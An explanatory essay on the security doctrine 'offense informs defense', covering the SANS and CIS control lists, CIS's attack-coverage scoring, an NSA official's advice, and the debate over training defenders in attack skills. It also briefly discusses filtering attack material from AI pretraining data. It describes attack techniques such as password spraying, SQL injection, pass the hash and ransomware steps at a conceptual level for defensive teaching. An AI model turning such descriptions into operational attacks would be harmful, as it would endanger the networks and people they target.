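# "Offense informs defense": how much attack knowledge does computer security need, and should AI models be trained on it?

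## What does "offense informs defense" mean, and where did it come from?

"Offense informs defense" is the doctrine in computer security that defenders should use knowledge of successful attacks to choose, build and test their defenses. Critics answer that most protection comes from sound engineering and routine upkeep, neither of which requires much skill at breaking in. The argument is more than twenty years old, and companies that train AI models now face it too, because they must decide how much writing about attacks their models should learn from.

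### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. Sendmail, the program that handled most email on Unix and Linux computers in the 1990s, had several. The SANS Institute, a US organization that trains security staff, warned in *How To Eliminate The Ten Most Critical Internet Security Threats* (2000) that attackers commonly sent Sendmail a specially written message, which the program processed as instructions to mail them the machine's password file. That message was an exploit, a working means of taking advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a correction to the program that removes the vulnerability, so the same message no longer works once an administrator has installed the patch.

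A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A bank might hire a firm to spend two weeks attacking its website and then report the weaknesses it finds. A red team imitates a particular adversary attacking a whole organization, often without warning the staff on duty. Its members might send the accounts department a fake invoice, then see how far they can get and whether anyone notices.

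Cyber hygiene is routine protective upkeep: keeping an inventory of machines and programs, patching them, choosing secure settings, requiring strong logins, giving each account only the access it needs (least privilege) and making backups. For example, someone who changes the factory password on a new router needs to know that attackers try factory passwords, but very little else about attackers.

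### The lists of 2000 and 2001

The practice came before the slogan. On February 15, 2000, during a wave of attacks that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working, thirty internet experts met President Clinton. The meeting led to a project to list the flaws that attackers exploited most often. Forty-two people contributed, including Alan Paller of SANS and Tony Sager of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. SANS published the list, called the Top Ten, that June.

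The group's reasoning began with system administrators, who said they left flaws open because they faced more than 500 potential problems, could not tell which were the most dangerous and had no time to fix them all. Attackers were opportunists who scanned the internet for the best-known holes and used whatever tools were easiest to get, so a handful of flaws accounted for most successful break-ins. In Solar Sunrise, a series of intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1998, attackers used a single vulnerability to break into most of the compromised systems. When attackers concentrate on a few flaws, a defender who knows which ones they favor can gain a lot of safety with a little work, though how much is less certain. Years later, one of the contributors wrote in Security Current that the ten threats accounted for over 70 percent of successful attacks, but gave no source for the figure.

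A longer list, the Top Twenty, followed on October 1, 2001. SANS drew it up with the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, and the SANS Institute's *The Twenty Most Critical Internet Security Vulnerabilities* (2001) reports that thousands of organizations had used the first list to decide what to fix first. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, released a free program that scanned for the twenty flaws at the same time, according to the SANS Institute's *SANS NewsBites* (2001). The opening entries, reprinted in HITB's *The FBI Top 20 Flaws Exploited by Internet Hackers* (2001), are software left in its default configuration, accounts with weak passwords or none, missing backups, too many open network ports and missing logs. Much of what the experts found attackers exploiting was neglected basic security, which had little to do with clever technique.

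### The tenet of 2008 and the Consensus Audit Guidelines

In *What's in a Name?*, Sager traces the next step to the mid-2000s, when he led the NSA organization that searched for vulnerabilities in government systems. His staff kept finding the same problems everywhere. There was plenty of security guidance by then, some of it from the NSA, but most readers were "more overwhelmed than empowered", and they most often asked him what to do first. He called a meeting to answer that question, which produced a two-page letter to friends elsewhere in government. The letter grew into a large volunteer project under the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

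In January 2008, President Bush signed a secret directive that set up the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a program to protect federal networks. CSIS's *Twenty Important Controls for Effective Cyber Defense and FISMA Compliance* names "offense must inform defense" as a central tenet of that initiative, and explains that effective defenses must be built on knowledge of attacks that have actually compromised systems.

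The attribution is hard to confirm. *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* (Aftergood, 2010) recalls that the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2008 about the initiative's secrecy. The phrase does not appear in the White House's public summary, *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2010), or in the legible parts of the directive itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54, Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-23* (2008), some of which remains classified. The directive does contain the idea, however. In it, Bush directed that "other cyber activities" should inform the work of protection, and he asked for a plan to use offensive capabilities in defending US systems. Under the program that the White House described in 2010, the Department of Homeland Security could load attack patterns that the NSA had learned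 from its foreign intelligence work into sensors on civilian government networks.

In December 2008, Melissa Hathaway, who coordinated cyber policy for the Director of National Intelligence, told a conference that government security was falling behind the threat. AFCEA's *Cyberwarfare Looms Large in Information Systems* reports that one of her reasons was that for years the offense had not been allowed to inform the defense, a rule that had since changed. "Offense" here seems to mean the officials who broke into foreign networks and knew from experience how such attacks work. On this reading, the tenet began as a demand that they share what they knew with their colleagues on the defensive side.

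The CSIS project published its results in February 2009 as the Consensus Audit Guidelines, a list of twenty controls, or protective measures that an auditor can check. The drafters came from the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, the Government Accountability Office and SANS. In Nextgov's *Cybersecurity audit guidelines recommended* (2009), Paller said the work had begun early in 2008, after it became clear that intruders had deeply penetrated defense contractors' systems. He thought the government's fundamental error had been taking advice on defense from "people who had never understood the offense".

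"Audit" was in the title because of a second grievance, which concerned the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). The act required agencies to document their security and inspectors to review it. *Focus on the First Six CIS Critical Security Controls* (2019) says that auditors gave every requirement equal weight, so security teams did too, and spread limited money over measures of very unequal value. That autumn the SANS Institute (2009) reported that auditors also complained, because they could measure only paperwork, which did not show whether the key controls worked. Many agencies' technology chiefs added, mostly in private, that consultants' fees for FISMA reports had used up the budget for real improvements. SANS was not a neutral source, since it had helped write the alternative, but its complaint explains why the guidelines let staff check fifteen of the twenty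 controls by automatic measurement, which the slogan alone would not explain. By November, in *Twenty Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense* (2009), the drafters had added tests for those fifteen and an appendix on the types of attack that had motivated each control.

In TaoSecurity's *Consensus Audit Guidelines Are Still Controls* (2009), the security blogger Richard Bejtlich agreed that organizations should adopt the twenty measures and called the list a step in the right direction, but he asked how many of the items were news to anyone. His main objection was that the guidelines dealt only with inputs. An organization could apply every control and still not know "the score of the game", meaning whether intruders were getting in. Knowing that a measure would have stopped past attacks doesn't show whether it stops them in a particular network.

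### What became of the wording

SANS took over maintaining the list, and people began calling it the SANS Top 20. It is easily confused with the Top Twenty of 2001, which listed flaws rather than protective measures. According to QualiWare, the Council on CyberSecurity, an independent nonprofit, took responsibility for the list in 2013. CIS took ownership in 2015 with version 6, and the list is now called the CIS Controls.

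The slogan stayed with the controls through later versions, though its meaning changed slightly each time. The SANS Institute's *Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense* (2013) lists it as one of two guiding principles, along with the maxim that prevention is ideal but detection is a must. CIS gave it its strictest form in version 7.1, which places it first among five tenets and admits only controls "that can be shown to stop known real-world attacks". Version 8, released in May 2021, puts "Offense Informs Defense" first among its design principles and says that CIS selects, drops and ranks controls based "on data and on specific knowledge of attacker behavior and how to stop it". This describes how the editors choose controls, but no longer requires proof that each one stops real attacks.

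Version 8.1, released in June 2024, has no such heading. CIS lists its design principles as context, coexistence and consistency, and the slogan is also missing from the introduction to the full guide, CIS (2025). The omission does not show that CIS changed its mind, because version 8.1 was a small revision meant to disturb users as little as possible, and the three principles describe that revision. The same introduction still describes how the controls began as an effort to identify the most common and important real attacks and turn that knowledge into action. CIS also still scores its individual measures, which it calls safeguards, against patterns of attack (the next section explains how). CIS has said that it is working on ideas for version 9, but in June 2026 it still offered 8.1 as the latest version.

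These documents have included hygiene nearly from the start, although critics often contrast it with the doctrine. *Twenty Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense* already has a hygiene category, on the grounds that a well-managed network is usually a much harder target. CIS now sorts its safeguards into three cumulative groups and defines the first, Implementation Group 1 (IG1), as "essential cyber hygiene", which every organization should have in place against the most common attacks. The label used to be "basic" cyber hygiene, but Sager explains that it changed because some people took "basic" to mean "easy". Supporters and critics of the doctrine can therefore both count it as a success when a small firm patches its machines and keeps good backups. Supporters will say that attack data put those measures on the list, while critics will say that any competent engineer would have included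 them anyway.

### Three claims in one slogan

Much of the disagreement over "offense informs defense" arises because the phrase combines three claims. One can accept any of them and reject the others, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim is that attack data should set priorities. The version 8 wording amounts to this claim, which requires very little of most defenders, since a few analysts study the attacks and everyone else follows their list. An administrator who patched Sendmail in 2000 on SANS's advice got the full benefit without knowing how to write the malicious email. This assumes that one list can serve many organizations. Dr. Dobb's Digest (2009) defended that assumption by arguing that nearly everyone runs the same common technology and so faces many of the same threats. Even an attacker targeting a particular victim doesn't need special methods while the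 common ones still work.

A much more demanding claim is that defenders should learn to attack. Paller's remark about people who never understood the offense leans toward this claim, although strictly he was asking only for better-informed advisers. The full version, familiar from security courses, is that an administrator or analyst will defend better after breaking into practice systems. This training takes time, and it spreads attack skills far more widely than a priority list does. The security engineers Marcus Ranum (who was on the editorial team of SANS's newsletter in 2001) and Adam Shostack object mainly to this claim, for reasons discussed later.

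The remaining claim is that defenses should be tested by attacking them. SANS was already recommending this in 2000, when it advised checking for weak passwords by running password-cracking programs against one's own users, after obtaining written authority. Red team exercises were among the twenty controls of 2009, and penetration testing is the eighteenth and last control in the current guide from CIS. Such testing answers part of Bejtlich's complaint, since it shows what happens when someone tries to get in. The testers need real attacking skill, but not many are needed, and an organization can hire them from outside.

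The statistics that justified patching Sendmail before some obscure program are good evidence for using attack data to set priorities, but they are no evidence that the person installing the patch should know how to exploit the flaw.

### Three levels of attack knowledge

"Knowledge of attacks" can also mean anything from a statistic about them to working attack code. In one common crime, an employee opens a phishing email, a message that poses as something trustworthy. Some days later, the company finds its files scrambled and a note demanding payment for the key. The program that scrambled them is called ransomware.

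One level of attack knowledge is statistical: which attacks happen, how often, and through which weaknesses. An insurer might report what share of its ransomware claims began with an email, how many victims let staff log in with only a password, and how many had working backups. A manager can act on those figures by requiring a second login step and keeping a copy of the files offline, without knowing what the intruders did on the network.

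A technique description explains how a step of an attack works and what traces it leaves, but doesn't provide a ready means of carrying it out. In this case, the email carries an attachment that starts a small script when the employee opens it. The script fetches a program that gives the intruders remote control. They collect passwords from the first machine, use them to reach the file servers, delete any backups they find there and then run the ransomware. Each step leaves signs, such as a word processor launching a command-line tool, which it rarely does in legitimate use, or one account logging in to dozens of machines overnight. Analysts use descriptions like these to write alarms for monitoring systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, keeps a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, called MITRE ATT&CK (hereafter, the MITRE catalogue).

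Exploit detail is code or instructions sufficient to carry out an attack on a particular system. Here it would include the attachment with its working script, the changes that got it past one company's mail filter, and the code that takes over one version of one file server. Both a red team hired to repeat the attack and a criminal hoping to copy it would want all of this.

The levels differ in how much skilled work a reader would still have to do to carry out a successful attack. That amount depends on the reader, so the boundaries between levels are not sharp. SANS's account of the Sendmail trick was a technique description, because it told administrators what the malicious email did without printing one. A good programmer of the day could still have used it as a starting point for an attack. Patches can also help attackers, because anyone able to compare the old program with the new one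 can often see where the flaw was.

### Learning from text, and filtering it

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, gets most of its general knowledge from a first training stage called pretraining. Developers have it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct words slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and many skills, including whatever the text contained about computer security, from patch notices and incident reports to exploit code. Data filtering means removing chosen material from that text before the model trains on it. Typically, keyword rules or a smaller model score each document, and developers discard those above some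 threshold. Filtering differs from teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests, which may leave the knowledge inside it. It also differs from leaving out cyber task training, a later stage in which a model practices security tasks. A filtered model may still piece together some of the missing material from the text that remains. Developers also have to decide how much to filter. They could remove only exploit code, or technique descriptions as well, or everything about attacks, which would include SANS's advice from 2000 on what to patch first.

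## How is knowledge of attacks turned into a list of defenses?

According to CIS (2016), the early editors of what became the CIS Controls checked possible controls against a simple, informal list of attacks that experts had seen first-hand. In *A Community Attack Model*, slides he presented in February 2016 after joining CIS, Sager describes the starting point as "a few friends that I trust", to whom the project later added thousands more. Outsiders had little way to check the attacks on that list. CIS has since built a procedure that starts with published incident data and ends with a score for each safeguard.

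### The Community Attack Model

The change began with the Data Breach Investigations Report, in which the telecommunications company Verizon analyzes break-ins each year. For the 2013 to 2015 editions, a volunteer team matched the main types of attack in the report to the controls that would counter them. The Community Attack Model of 2016 was a plan to do the same with many sources.

The model is a grid whose nine columns are the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance through delivery and the initial break-in to the attacker's final objective. Its five rows are a defender's tasks: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Analysts fill each cell with measures for that task at that stage, so mail filtering goes in the cell for protection during delivery. A company can then enter the security products it uses in a second copy of the grid. It may find that it has spent heavily on keeping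 attackers out and very little on detecting those who get in.

CIS's analysts summarized attacks by type and deliberately left out "complex, nuanced, and highly targeted actions". Defenders were already overwhelmed by a surplus of tools, standards and threat reports, which CIS calls the "Fog of More". CIS argues that the hard part is translating information into action. Sager adds in his slides that most organizations can't do this analysis on their own, or can't repeat it.

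### How CIS scores the safeguards

The Community Defense Model followed in July 2020, and its second version in September 2021. It ties each safeguard to particular techniques in the MITRE catalogue.

As CIS (2020) explains, analysts start with incident reports and pick the five most important types of attack: malware (malicious software in general), ransomware, web application hacking, insiders' misuse of their access, and targeted intrusions. The first version relied mainly on Verizon's 2019 report. Curtis Dukes, who runs the program at CIS, told the security company Tripwire that the analysis had since expanded to 35 sources.

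The analysts then describe each type of attack by the set of MITRE catalogue techniques it uses, and they call this set its attack pattern. The pattern for ransomware includes encrypting files and the earlier steps intruders take to get into the network and move around it.

The next step is to match defenses to attack techniques. MITRE lists general countermeasures for many of its techniques, and CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* describes using these to link CIS safeguards to the techniques. If MITRE recommends backups against a technique, for instance, CIS can count its own backup safeguards as defenses against it. This was fairly crude in version 1, where CIS matched safeguards to whole countermeasures. For version 2, CIS matched safeguards to sub-techniques, the catalogue's finer divisions, and counted only those that a safeguard could block or detect.

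In the last step, analysts calculate coverage, which is the share of techniques in a pattern that at least one safeguard defends against. They can also rank the safeguards by how many techniques each one defends against.

Safeguard 4.1, "Establish and Maintain a Secure Configuration Process", ranked first. It means deciding how to set up machines safely and checking that they stay that way. Dukes told Tripwire that many attacks succeed because unneeded network ports are open or because users can reach data they don't need. The ranking also favors broad safeguards, since one that covers the settings of every laptop, server and phone will apply to more attack techniques than one that covers only backups. CIS has a stake in this result because it publishes recommended settings and sells preconfigured systems.

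Separately, CIS sorted the safeguards into its three Implementation Groups, mainly by how expensive and difficult they are to put in place, with the cheapest and easiest in IG1. The sorting relied on judgment rather than actual prices. In 2021 Dukes told Government Technology that working out what each measure costs was still a goal.

CIS also drew up the groups before it built the Community Defense Model, so the coverage figures played no part in selecting IG1. One of the model's first purposes was to find out how good a defense the existing IG1 would provide. Although CIS had written in 2016 that knowledge of real attacks must be "the key factor" in valuing a defensive measure, it relied heavily on ease of use to decide which measures everyone should adopt first. Attack knowledge still influenced the choice, because experts had compiled the longer list with attacks in mind.

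CIS (2021) reported that all 153 safeguards cover about 86 percent of the techniques in the MITRE catalogue. IG1, which contains only 56 of the safeguards, covers 77 percent of malware techniques, 78 percent of ransomware techniques, 83 percent of those used in targeted intrusions, and 86 percent each for web application hacking and insider misuse. For the five attack types combined, CIS puts coverage at 77 percent for IG1 and 91 percent for the full set, so the other 97 safeguards, which are generally harder and more expensive to implement, add 14 percentage points.

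### A ransomware example

In the earlier example, an employee opened a phishing email and the company later found its files scrambled. Suppose the intruders also copied some files before scrambling them, and that the attack pattern had only four techniques. The table shows a simplified matching of safeguards to these techniques. Real patterns are much longer, and CIS (2024) publishes its full matching.

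| Technique | What the intruders do | A safeguard that answers it | In IG1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Send an employee a malicious attachment | Train staff to recognize such messages | Yes |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service | Copy files to an online storage account | Run software that looks for sensitive data leaving the network | No |
| Inhibit System Recovery | Delete the backups they can reach | Keep one backup isolated from the network | Yes |
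| Data Encrypted for Impact | Scramble the files | Make automatic backups, so that staff can restore the files | Yes |

IG1 covers three of the four techniques, or 75 percent. A company that adopted the full set of safeguards would cover all four.

### What the percentage does not show

Covering 75 percent of the techniques does not mean stopping 75 percent of attacks. In the example, the company can restore its files, but the intruders can still threaten to publish what they copied, so the company could cover three techniques out of four and still end up paying. *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense* (McIntosh and Stocchetti, 2022), a guide for small and medium-sized organizations, describes this kind of extortion as a newer development in ransomware.

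The percentage can also make a defense look weaker than it is. A mail filter that reliably caught the malicious attachment would stop this attack before the other three steps, even though it addresses only a quarter of the techniques.

The calculation also gives every technique equal weight, whether intruders use it daily or once a year. The score therefore depends on how finely the catalogue divides techniques. If the analysts listed phishing by attachment, by link and by messaging service as three techniques, staff training would counter all three, and IG1's coverage in the example would rise to five out of six, or 83 percent, even though the company would be no safer.

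CIS's own figures also changed between versions. IG1's coverage of the whole catalogue rose from about 62 percent in version 1 to 74 percent in version 2, while its coverage of insider misuse fell from 100 percent to 86 percent. In version 2, IG1 alone covered 83 percent of the techniques in targeted intrusions, more than the 80 percent that the full set of safeguards had covered in version 1. Between versions, CIS had changed its matching method, its data and the controls, and MITRE had revised the catalogue, so the differences aren't evidence that real networks became easier or harder to attack.

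A safeguard that "covers" a technique doesn't necessarily prevent it. Training counts as covering phishing, although in a large company somebody will eventually open the attachment. Backups don't prevent the scrambling of files, but they make it possible to recover. In version 2, a safeguard can also count as covering a technique if it detects it, which helps only if someone acts on the warning. In *Cyber-Attack Defense*, Jarose applies a similar matching to CIS's guides to secure settings and explains that a match means the setting "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" a step. The figures also assume that an organization has fully implemented every safeguard. McIntosh and Stocchetti warn that the real effect will depend on how well it has done so and on how determined its attackers are.

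A determined attacker can also switch to a technique that the list doesn't cover. Tripwire notes that the appendices to version 2 list the techniques that match no safeguard and those with no known countermeasure. Dukes told Government Technology that the model was "not a magic bullet or a perfect system".

A third version may deal with part of this. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), a June presentation, announced that version 3 would come out that year and show when in an attack each safeguard takes effect. That would help with cases like the mail filter, where stopping an attack early makes the later steps irrelevant. It still wouldn't measure how many attacks fail, which requires data both from organizations that have adopted the safeguards and from those that haven't.

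### Who has to know about attacks

Dukes told Tripwire that the model replaces each company's separate reading of threat reports with a "central shared labor of translation, from attacks to action". The people involved need very different amounts of attack knowledge. Investigators who reconstruct a break-in may have to examine the intruders' code, which is exploit detail. The analysts at CIS need attack statistics to choose the five attack types, and descriptions of techniques to match safeguards to those types, but their procedure doesn't require a working exploit. An administrator at the end of the process receives an instruction and perhaps a sentence explaining it.

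The *Blueprint* shows that this explanation can be short. McIntosh and Stocchetti picked 40 of the IG1 safeguards for organizations with small technical teams and little security expertise, and they say these cover over 70 percent of ransomware techniques. They recommend starting with 14 of them. Under these, a firm lists its devices, programs, data and accounts, decides who may have access to what, withdraws that access when people leave, and sets up a process for fixing known flaws. They want devices listed because an attacker may find it easier to compromise and use one that nobody knows is there. An office manager can close a former employee's account without knowing how an intruder would use it.

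Secure configuration requires knowing which of a system's many settings are dangerous. A small firm can rely on experts for this too, because CIS publishes recommended settings for common products.

Detection is harder to turn into instructions that others can follow. McIntosh and Stocchetti left detection safeguards out because of their "complexity and technical nature", and strongly advised firms to get help with them from a security company. Instructions for installing patches can be much the same everywhere, but someone watching a network for intruders has to judge whether a particular login or program looks wrong.

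CIS designed this process so that ordinary defenders wouldn't have to learn to attack, and the defenses it gives them are mostly cyber hygiene. The process therefore supports "offense informs defense" mainly as a claim about setting priorities.

The coverage figures can't show whether competent engineers would have written much the same list without the attack data, because they compare IG1 with the rest of CIS's own list, not with one that engineers drew up independently. Some of CIS's choices sound like ordinary engineering judgment. Dukes said CIS had changed its priorities over the years as attacks changed, but he explained data protection's move up to third place by saying "it just made sense to us".

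### Advice from the NSA's chief hacker

If studying attacks mostly leads to hygiene, then someone who attacks networks for a living should recommend a good deal of it. A rare chance to check this came when Rob Joyce gave a talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, at the USENIX Enigma security conference in San Francisco (Joyce, 2016). At the time, Joyce led Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, and he had earlier been second in command of the agency's defensive side. He explained what makes such break-ins difficult.

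The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) reduces Joyce's talk to one piece of advice, to know your network and every device on it. Joyce said that his staff often knew a network better than the people who had designed it. He also wanted companies to install patches automatically and restrict what each account could do. eWeek adds two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) and shutting down unused services, which Joyce called "not a new or amazingly insightful piece of advice". Kandek (2016), writing for a company that sells vulnerability scanners, reports in *What is the Apex Predator Doing to Get Your Information?* that Joyce recommended secure standard settings and called slow patching an "inexcusable practice". Joyce also warned about passwords that programmers leave inside scripts.

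That makes seven hygiene recommendations. The same accounts include about six that go further: allowing only approved programs to run, dividing the network into separate segments, installing software that makes flaws harder to exploit, checking the reputation of unfamiliar programs and websites, monitoring for unusual behavior, and hiring penetration testers. The software vendor CyberCNS lists the first of these under the second Implementation Group, not IG1. So hygiene made up roughly half of the advice, though the exact share depends on how one groups the items.

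Much of the other half doesn't require defenders to know how to break in, either. An engineer can divide a network into segments with only a general understanding that this limits an intruder's movement. Monitoring and penetration testing require more knowledge of attacks. Joyce gave the example of a legitimate user's account that suddenly opens network data for the first time, which he considered a likely sign of a break-in. Someone has to know to look for this. According to Markman in *Fast-Forward*, Joyce also heavily emphasized "pass the hash", a technique in which an intruder logs in with the stored, scrambled form of a password without discovering the password itself. A defender who had never heard of it might assume that scrambled passwords were useless to a thief.

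Joyce's experience was perhaps most useful for identifying what defenders could worry about less. He said that government hackers relied less on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, than many people believed, and that persistence would get attackers into large corporate networks by easier and less risky routes. One reason, according to Kandek, is that known flaws often come with public documentation and sample exploit code, so an attacker who finds one unpatched has little left to do. A company that spent its budget on rare threats while patching slowly would have had its priorities backwards, and only someone who knew real operations could say so with authority.

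There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on one talk by a spy agency. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found "nothing really surprising" in it and guessed that the NSA, confident in its own methods, didn't expect the advice to slow it down much. Hackett (2016), in *NSA Top Hacker*, called the advice "part common sense" and noted that Joyce never mentioned one of his unit's known techniques, slipping forged data into a target's internet traffic. An official who withholds his best methods will naturally talk more about hygiene. Joyce did tell the audience that "well-run networks really do make our job hard", as Ferran (2016) reports in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*, but he also said that his people would keep poking and waiting until they got in.

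Joyce's account of the NSA's own penetration tests is harder to dismiss. The Register reports that his hackers would test a network, give its owners a list of vulnerabilities, and return two years later to find many of the flaws still there. They had learned to try the flaws from the previous report first. The owners had that list from some of the most skilled attackers in the country, so fixing the flaws on it would probably have helped them more than a better understanding of attacks.

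## Why do many teachers and practitioners say defenders should learn to attack?

Many teachers and practitioners think that the people who run and watch networks should practice breaking into them. They don't think it is enough to fix the flaws on a list, which is mostly what the network owners in Joyce's story needed to do. They want ordinary defenders to learn technique descriptions and handle some exploit detail, far more than anyone needs to follow priorities that CIS has already set.

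### What students do in a SANS course

SANS, which helped to write the controls, also teaches this more demanding version of the doctrine. SANS Institute's *SEC504* describes the organization's flagship course in incident handling (investigating and stopping break-ins), which lasts six days and includes 44 practical exercises. Students begin by investigating a Windows machine, network records and a sample of malware. After that they spend most of their time attacking. They scan networks, guess passwords, and take over machines with Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. They also attack websites, get past software meant to block malicious programs, and use one compromised machine to reach others. After some of these attacks they study the logs to see what traces they left. On the last day they break into a fictitious company's systems and copy out its data.

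The SANS Institute recommends the course to incident handlers, system administrators and security architects, most of whom will never have jobs that involve attacking systems. Joshua Wright, who wrote the current version, says that students who use attackers' tools learn what happens in a break-in, why it happens and how to stop it. SANS sells the course, so it has an incentive to praise it, but the reasoning is plausible. Someone who has guessed passwords on a server and read its logs knows what password guessing looks like. Students can run exploits that other people wrote, so they work with the details of exploits without having to write any themselves.

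Other exercises set attackers and defenders against each other. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (Kranch, 2019) describes cyber defense exercises in which several "blue teams" each protect a similar network while a red team attacks them all. Other players imitate careless employees, and the blue teams are not allowed to counterattack. In another type of contest, every team patches the flaws in its own machine while writing exploits for its rivals' machines.

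In the mid-2000s, many companies opposed teaching students attack skills, according to the *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023). Universities now advertise such teaching. The University of Zagreb's graduate course *Offensive Security*, for example, trains students to plan and carry out attacks, on the grounds that this helps them prepare and check defenses.

### Knowing how a defense fails

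The security specialist Andreas Lindh (2014) thinks many defenders cannot tell whether their defenses work. He points out in *It is time for defenders to go on the offence* that a lot of them used to run networks or firewalls. They understand traffic very well, but not how exploits work or how attackers get around security products.

Lindh's main example is SIEM (security information and event management), a monitoring system that collects logs from across a company and flags suspicious events. Antivirus software does some good if someone just installs it and keeps it up to date, but a new SIEM owner may log in for the first time to find 12,000 "security events" and will get nothing from them without knowing what to look for. He recommends sending defenders to a class in penetration testing or exploit development.

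He also mentions SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's search field or another text box. A badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. In the logs this may look like a customer searching for a strange string of punctuation, and an analyst who has never heard of the attack could easily ignore it. But a page of explanation with a few examples would probably be enough for an analyst to recognize the common forms. Lindh makes a good case that analysts need descriptions of attack techniques, but a weaker one that they must carry out the attacks themselves.

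Practice is more useful for judging a particular product. An analyst can disguise the same injection in several ways and learn which versions get past the company's web filter. The seller may not know this or may not mention it. Lloyd (2026), in *teaching students cybersecurity attack methods*, estimates that only about 10 percent of people in the field work on red teams, but he supports teaching attacks to all students so that future defenders can see how well specific measures repel them.

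### Attackers adapt to standard advice

Even a defense that works today may not work for long. SensePost's *Offence oriented defence* (2013), a summary of the security firm's talk to defenders and auditors, makes this point about four standard measures: password rules, patching, antivirus software and the buffer zones between companies' internal networks and the internet.

A rule that locks an account after, say, five wrong passwords stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords on one account. The attacker can instead try one common password on a thousand accounts. No account has more than one failure, so none of them lock. If one employee in a thousand chose that password, the attacker gets in. SensePost calls this horizontal brute force. SANS calls it password spraying, and its students practice detecting it in Windows logs. A defender who knows the trick can set an alarm for failures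 spread over many accounts, which don't trigger the lockout rule.

SensePost compares standard practice to a wall that everyone builds. An attacker with a rope long enough for one wall can climb the others too, and attackers share their ropes. This complicates the case that Dr. Dobb's Digest made for one common list, because if most organizations share the same defenses as well as the same technology, one way around those defenses works nearly everywhere.

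It doesn't follow that every administrator should look for such tricks. Once one researcher has described password spraying, CIS or a software maker can add the new alarm to its standard advice, and everyone else can switch it on. SensePost's examples therefore support revising the lists often and paying some people to search for ways around them. The firm would probably find this too complacent, because it also argued that the basics are much harder than they sound and that organizations can achieve some of them only for a moment. That is a fair warning about hygiene, but learning to exploit unpatched machines won't fix a company's inability to keep them patched.

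### What exploits reveal about a system

Sendmail's programmers wrote it to deliver email, but the exploit described earlier showed that it would also run a stranger's commands. In *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks*, Bratus, Arce and colleagues (2014) argue that attack research is valuable mainly because it reveals such unintended behavior. They describe exploitation as a kind of programming, in which the attacker makes a system do things its designers never planned. Nobody can remove these behaviors or decide which ones matter until someone finds them. They compare this to cryptography, where people trust a cipher because they believe there is no efficient way to break it.

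Bratus and colleagues add that attack and defense often use the same methods. BlackICE Defender, which they call the first Windows firewall, protected a computer by inserting itself into the core of the operating system and changing how the system ran. Its makers patented the technique, and many rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, have since used it. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on export controls, defined "intrusion software" partly as software that changes a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Bratus and colleagues note that this also describes debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes, and hypervisors, which let one computer run several separate systems, so the agreement had to exempt both by name.

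Google collects exploits from outside researchers through a program called kCTF and studies how they work. According to the *Vision Statement*, Google then cuts off access to functions that nobody needs and builds defenses that block an entire class of exploit technique. Such a defense is much more useful than a patch for one flaw, and engineers probably couldn't design one without studying working exploits closely.

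However, the people in this example design systems, and their customers benefit without knowing anything about it. Bratus and colleagues ask for less than SANS does. They want every programmer, even those who never practice exploitation, to understand what it can and cannot do.

### The habit of questioning assumptions

Some teachers care less about particular attacks than about the "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system and asking how it could fail. Bruce Schneier has promoted the idea on his blog, Schneier on Security. In a comment on his post *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012), a reader asked whether one would learn more by having twenty people list ways to secure an exam or look for ways to cheat on it. Most people who have sat exams will suspect that those looking for ways to cheat would come up with more.

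Cappos and Weiss (2014), in *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors*, made the idea a programming exercise that requires little background. Students write a small guard program that must stop other programs from putting the letters MZ at the start of a file. The obvious method is to check each write and block any that contains MZ at that position. Students then try to beat one another's guards. One way is to write Z as the second character, then M as the first. Neither write contains MZ, but the file now begins with it. The student who wrote that guard had assumed, probably without noticing, that both letters would come in the same write.

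In earlier classes, about 80 percent of students wrote guards in which classmates could find a flaw, and most of the instructors who tried the exercise made mistakes too. These students managed to think like attackers on a small scale, with their classmates' code in front of them, though Adam Shostack objects that most people can't. What they gained as defenders is less clear. In a 2012 class, the share who correctly answered a question about how such guards work rose from 51 percent before the exercise to 84 percent after it. But the number of students answering fell from 57 to 38, and there was no comparison group. The question also tested whether they understood the concept, not whether they would write better guards.

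### Bejtlich's amendment

Richard Bejtlich, who had complained that the Consensus Audit Guidelines measured only inputs, returned to the slogan later in 2009 in TaoSecurity's *Offense and Defense Inform Each Other*. He agreed that defenders should learn from their red teams, but thought red teams should also learn from defenders. He wrote that a good red team breaks in using methods it knows, while a great one uses methods the adversary knows. A red team has to learn those methods from the people who detect and respond to real intrusions, because they know what the adversary does.

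Suppose a red team gets into a company through an obscure flaw in its door-control system, while the criminals who target the company send fake invoices to its accounts department. Fixing that flaw would make the company hardly any safer. If the red team had first talked to the staff who handle the fake invoices, it could have tested whether the accounts department would fall for a more convincing one.

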